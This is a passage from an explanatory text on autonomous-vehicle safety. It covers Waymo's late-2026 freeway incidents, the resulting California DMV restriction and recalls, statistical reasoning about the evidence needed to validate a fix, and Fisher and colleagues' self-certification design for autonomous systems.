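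The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had released another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the federal filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). All three cars on 9 November entered the same closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

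On 11 November, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the agency saw an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers and equipment in them. He noted that this happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The attempt to pass the police also contributed to the decision.

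The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo stopped driving on freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. Keeping the cars off freeways was the interim remedy while the company worked on a repair.

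Neither the regulators' statements nor the press reports link these incidents to a formal proof. The incidents are therefore evidence of how regulators and companies respond to violations, not of how reliable verified systems are. The main fault also seems to have been in Waymo's software, because closed lanes are an ordinary part of the freeway environment.

A second recall, filed the same day, is closer to a failed environment assumption. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. A design that works only while the officer stays in view assumes that nothing will come between the officer and the car. Waymo had completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

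### How much evidence a repair needs

Waymo emphasised that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. This is weak evidence that they posed little danger. If each incident had a 24% chance of injuring someone, independently of the others, there would still be about a 5% chance that all eleven passed without injury. The DMV's argument concerned the danger to workers on the road and didn't depend on past injuries.

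Waymo will need much more evidence to show that a new repair works. There were eleven incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or about one every four days. To show with 95% confidence that it has cut this rate to a tenth, the company would need about 109 days without an incident, with as much freeway driving as before, by the same calculation as for late messages. In June, it began returning cars to freeways nine days after the first updates.

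The incidents are also not independent, because cars with the same software tend to repeat a mistake at the same closure, as three did in November. Counting closures instead of cars would leave fewer events, so the trial would have to be longer. Waymo could save time by testing the cars at staged closures, where they meet the problem far more often than in ordinary driving, but it would have to show that the staged closures resemble real ones.

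Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, had already criticised Waymo's approach after the first freeway recall. Another investigation lends the criticism some support. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA is examining whether an update from late 2025 made Waymo's cars wait for school buses with flashing red lights, as intended. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo had announced that the update was in place.

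Waymo replies that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers (95% fewer, according to figures that Rivers cites). That may be true, and it matters for deciding whether the cars should be on the road. But closed lanes make up a tiny part of all driving, so an overall figure reveals little about them, and a claim that a repair works needs evidence from the situation the repair was meant to fix.

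### Certifying a system again after a change

A regulator's approval also depends on conditions that may change. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations. Fisher and colleagues stress that this is a legal assessment that the system is safe enough and its risk acceptable. Current methods often assume that engineers can identify a finite set of hazards beforehand and that this set stays the same for the system's whole life. Fisher and colleagues doubt that this is true of complex autonomous systems.

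After a change, the operator may have to recall the system and have it certified again, but some changes don't affect safety. Fisher and colleagues propose that the system should check whether it is still within the bounds of its certificate. They call this self-certification, although the system cannot renew its own certificate. It can only detect that it has left the certified bounds, or is about to, and act to keep the problem from getting worse.

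Their design gives the system two descriptions to consult:

- The safety model contains the assumptions, expectations and safeguards from the safety case.
- The self model describes the system's own parts and how each should behave.

If a sensor should send 20 updates a second according to the self model, but the rate drops to 10, the system can diagnose the sensor as faulty. It might then notify the operator, change its mission or rely on other sensors.

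In the two-car example, the safety model would include the scope recorded for the delay bound. The follower would check the radio software version and how busy the channel is, and would widen the gap if either was outside the permitted range, even if every message so far had arrived on time. This check could give an earlier warning than the watchdog.

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect data that arrives at the right rate is often harder to detect. The Waymo incidents illustrate a related difficulty. If a car fails to recognise a construction zone, it has no basis for detecting that it has left its permitted conditions. Someone else has to supply that information, such as a road authority that announces closures or staff who compare reports from many cars.

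Recording each assumption separately can reduce the work of a new certification. If the leader's manufacturer changes the radio software, the evidence for the delay bound and the 50 ms sending interval expires, but the brake tests remain valid. The engineers have to check that the new software introduces no further assumptions, and then repeat the radio trial, which takes another 42 hours of driving in dense traffic. Until they have the results, the delay bound is unconfirmed and the follower should keep the larger gap. If the bound stays at 100 ms, the proof needs no change.
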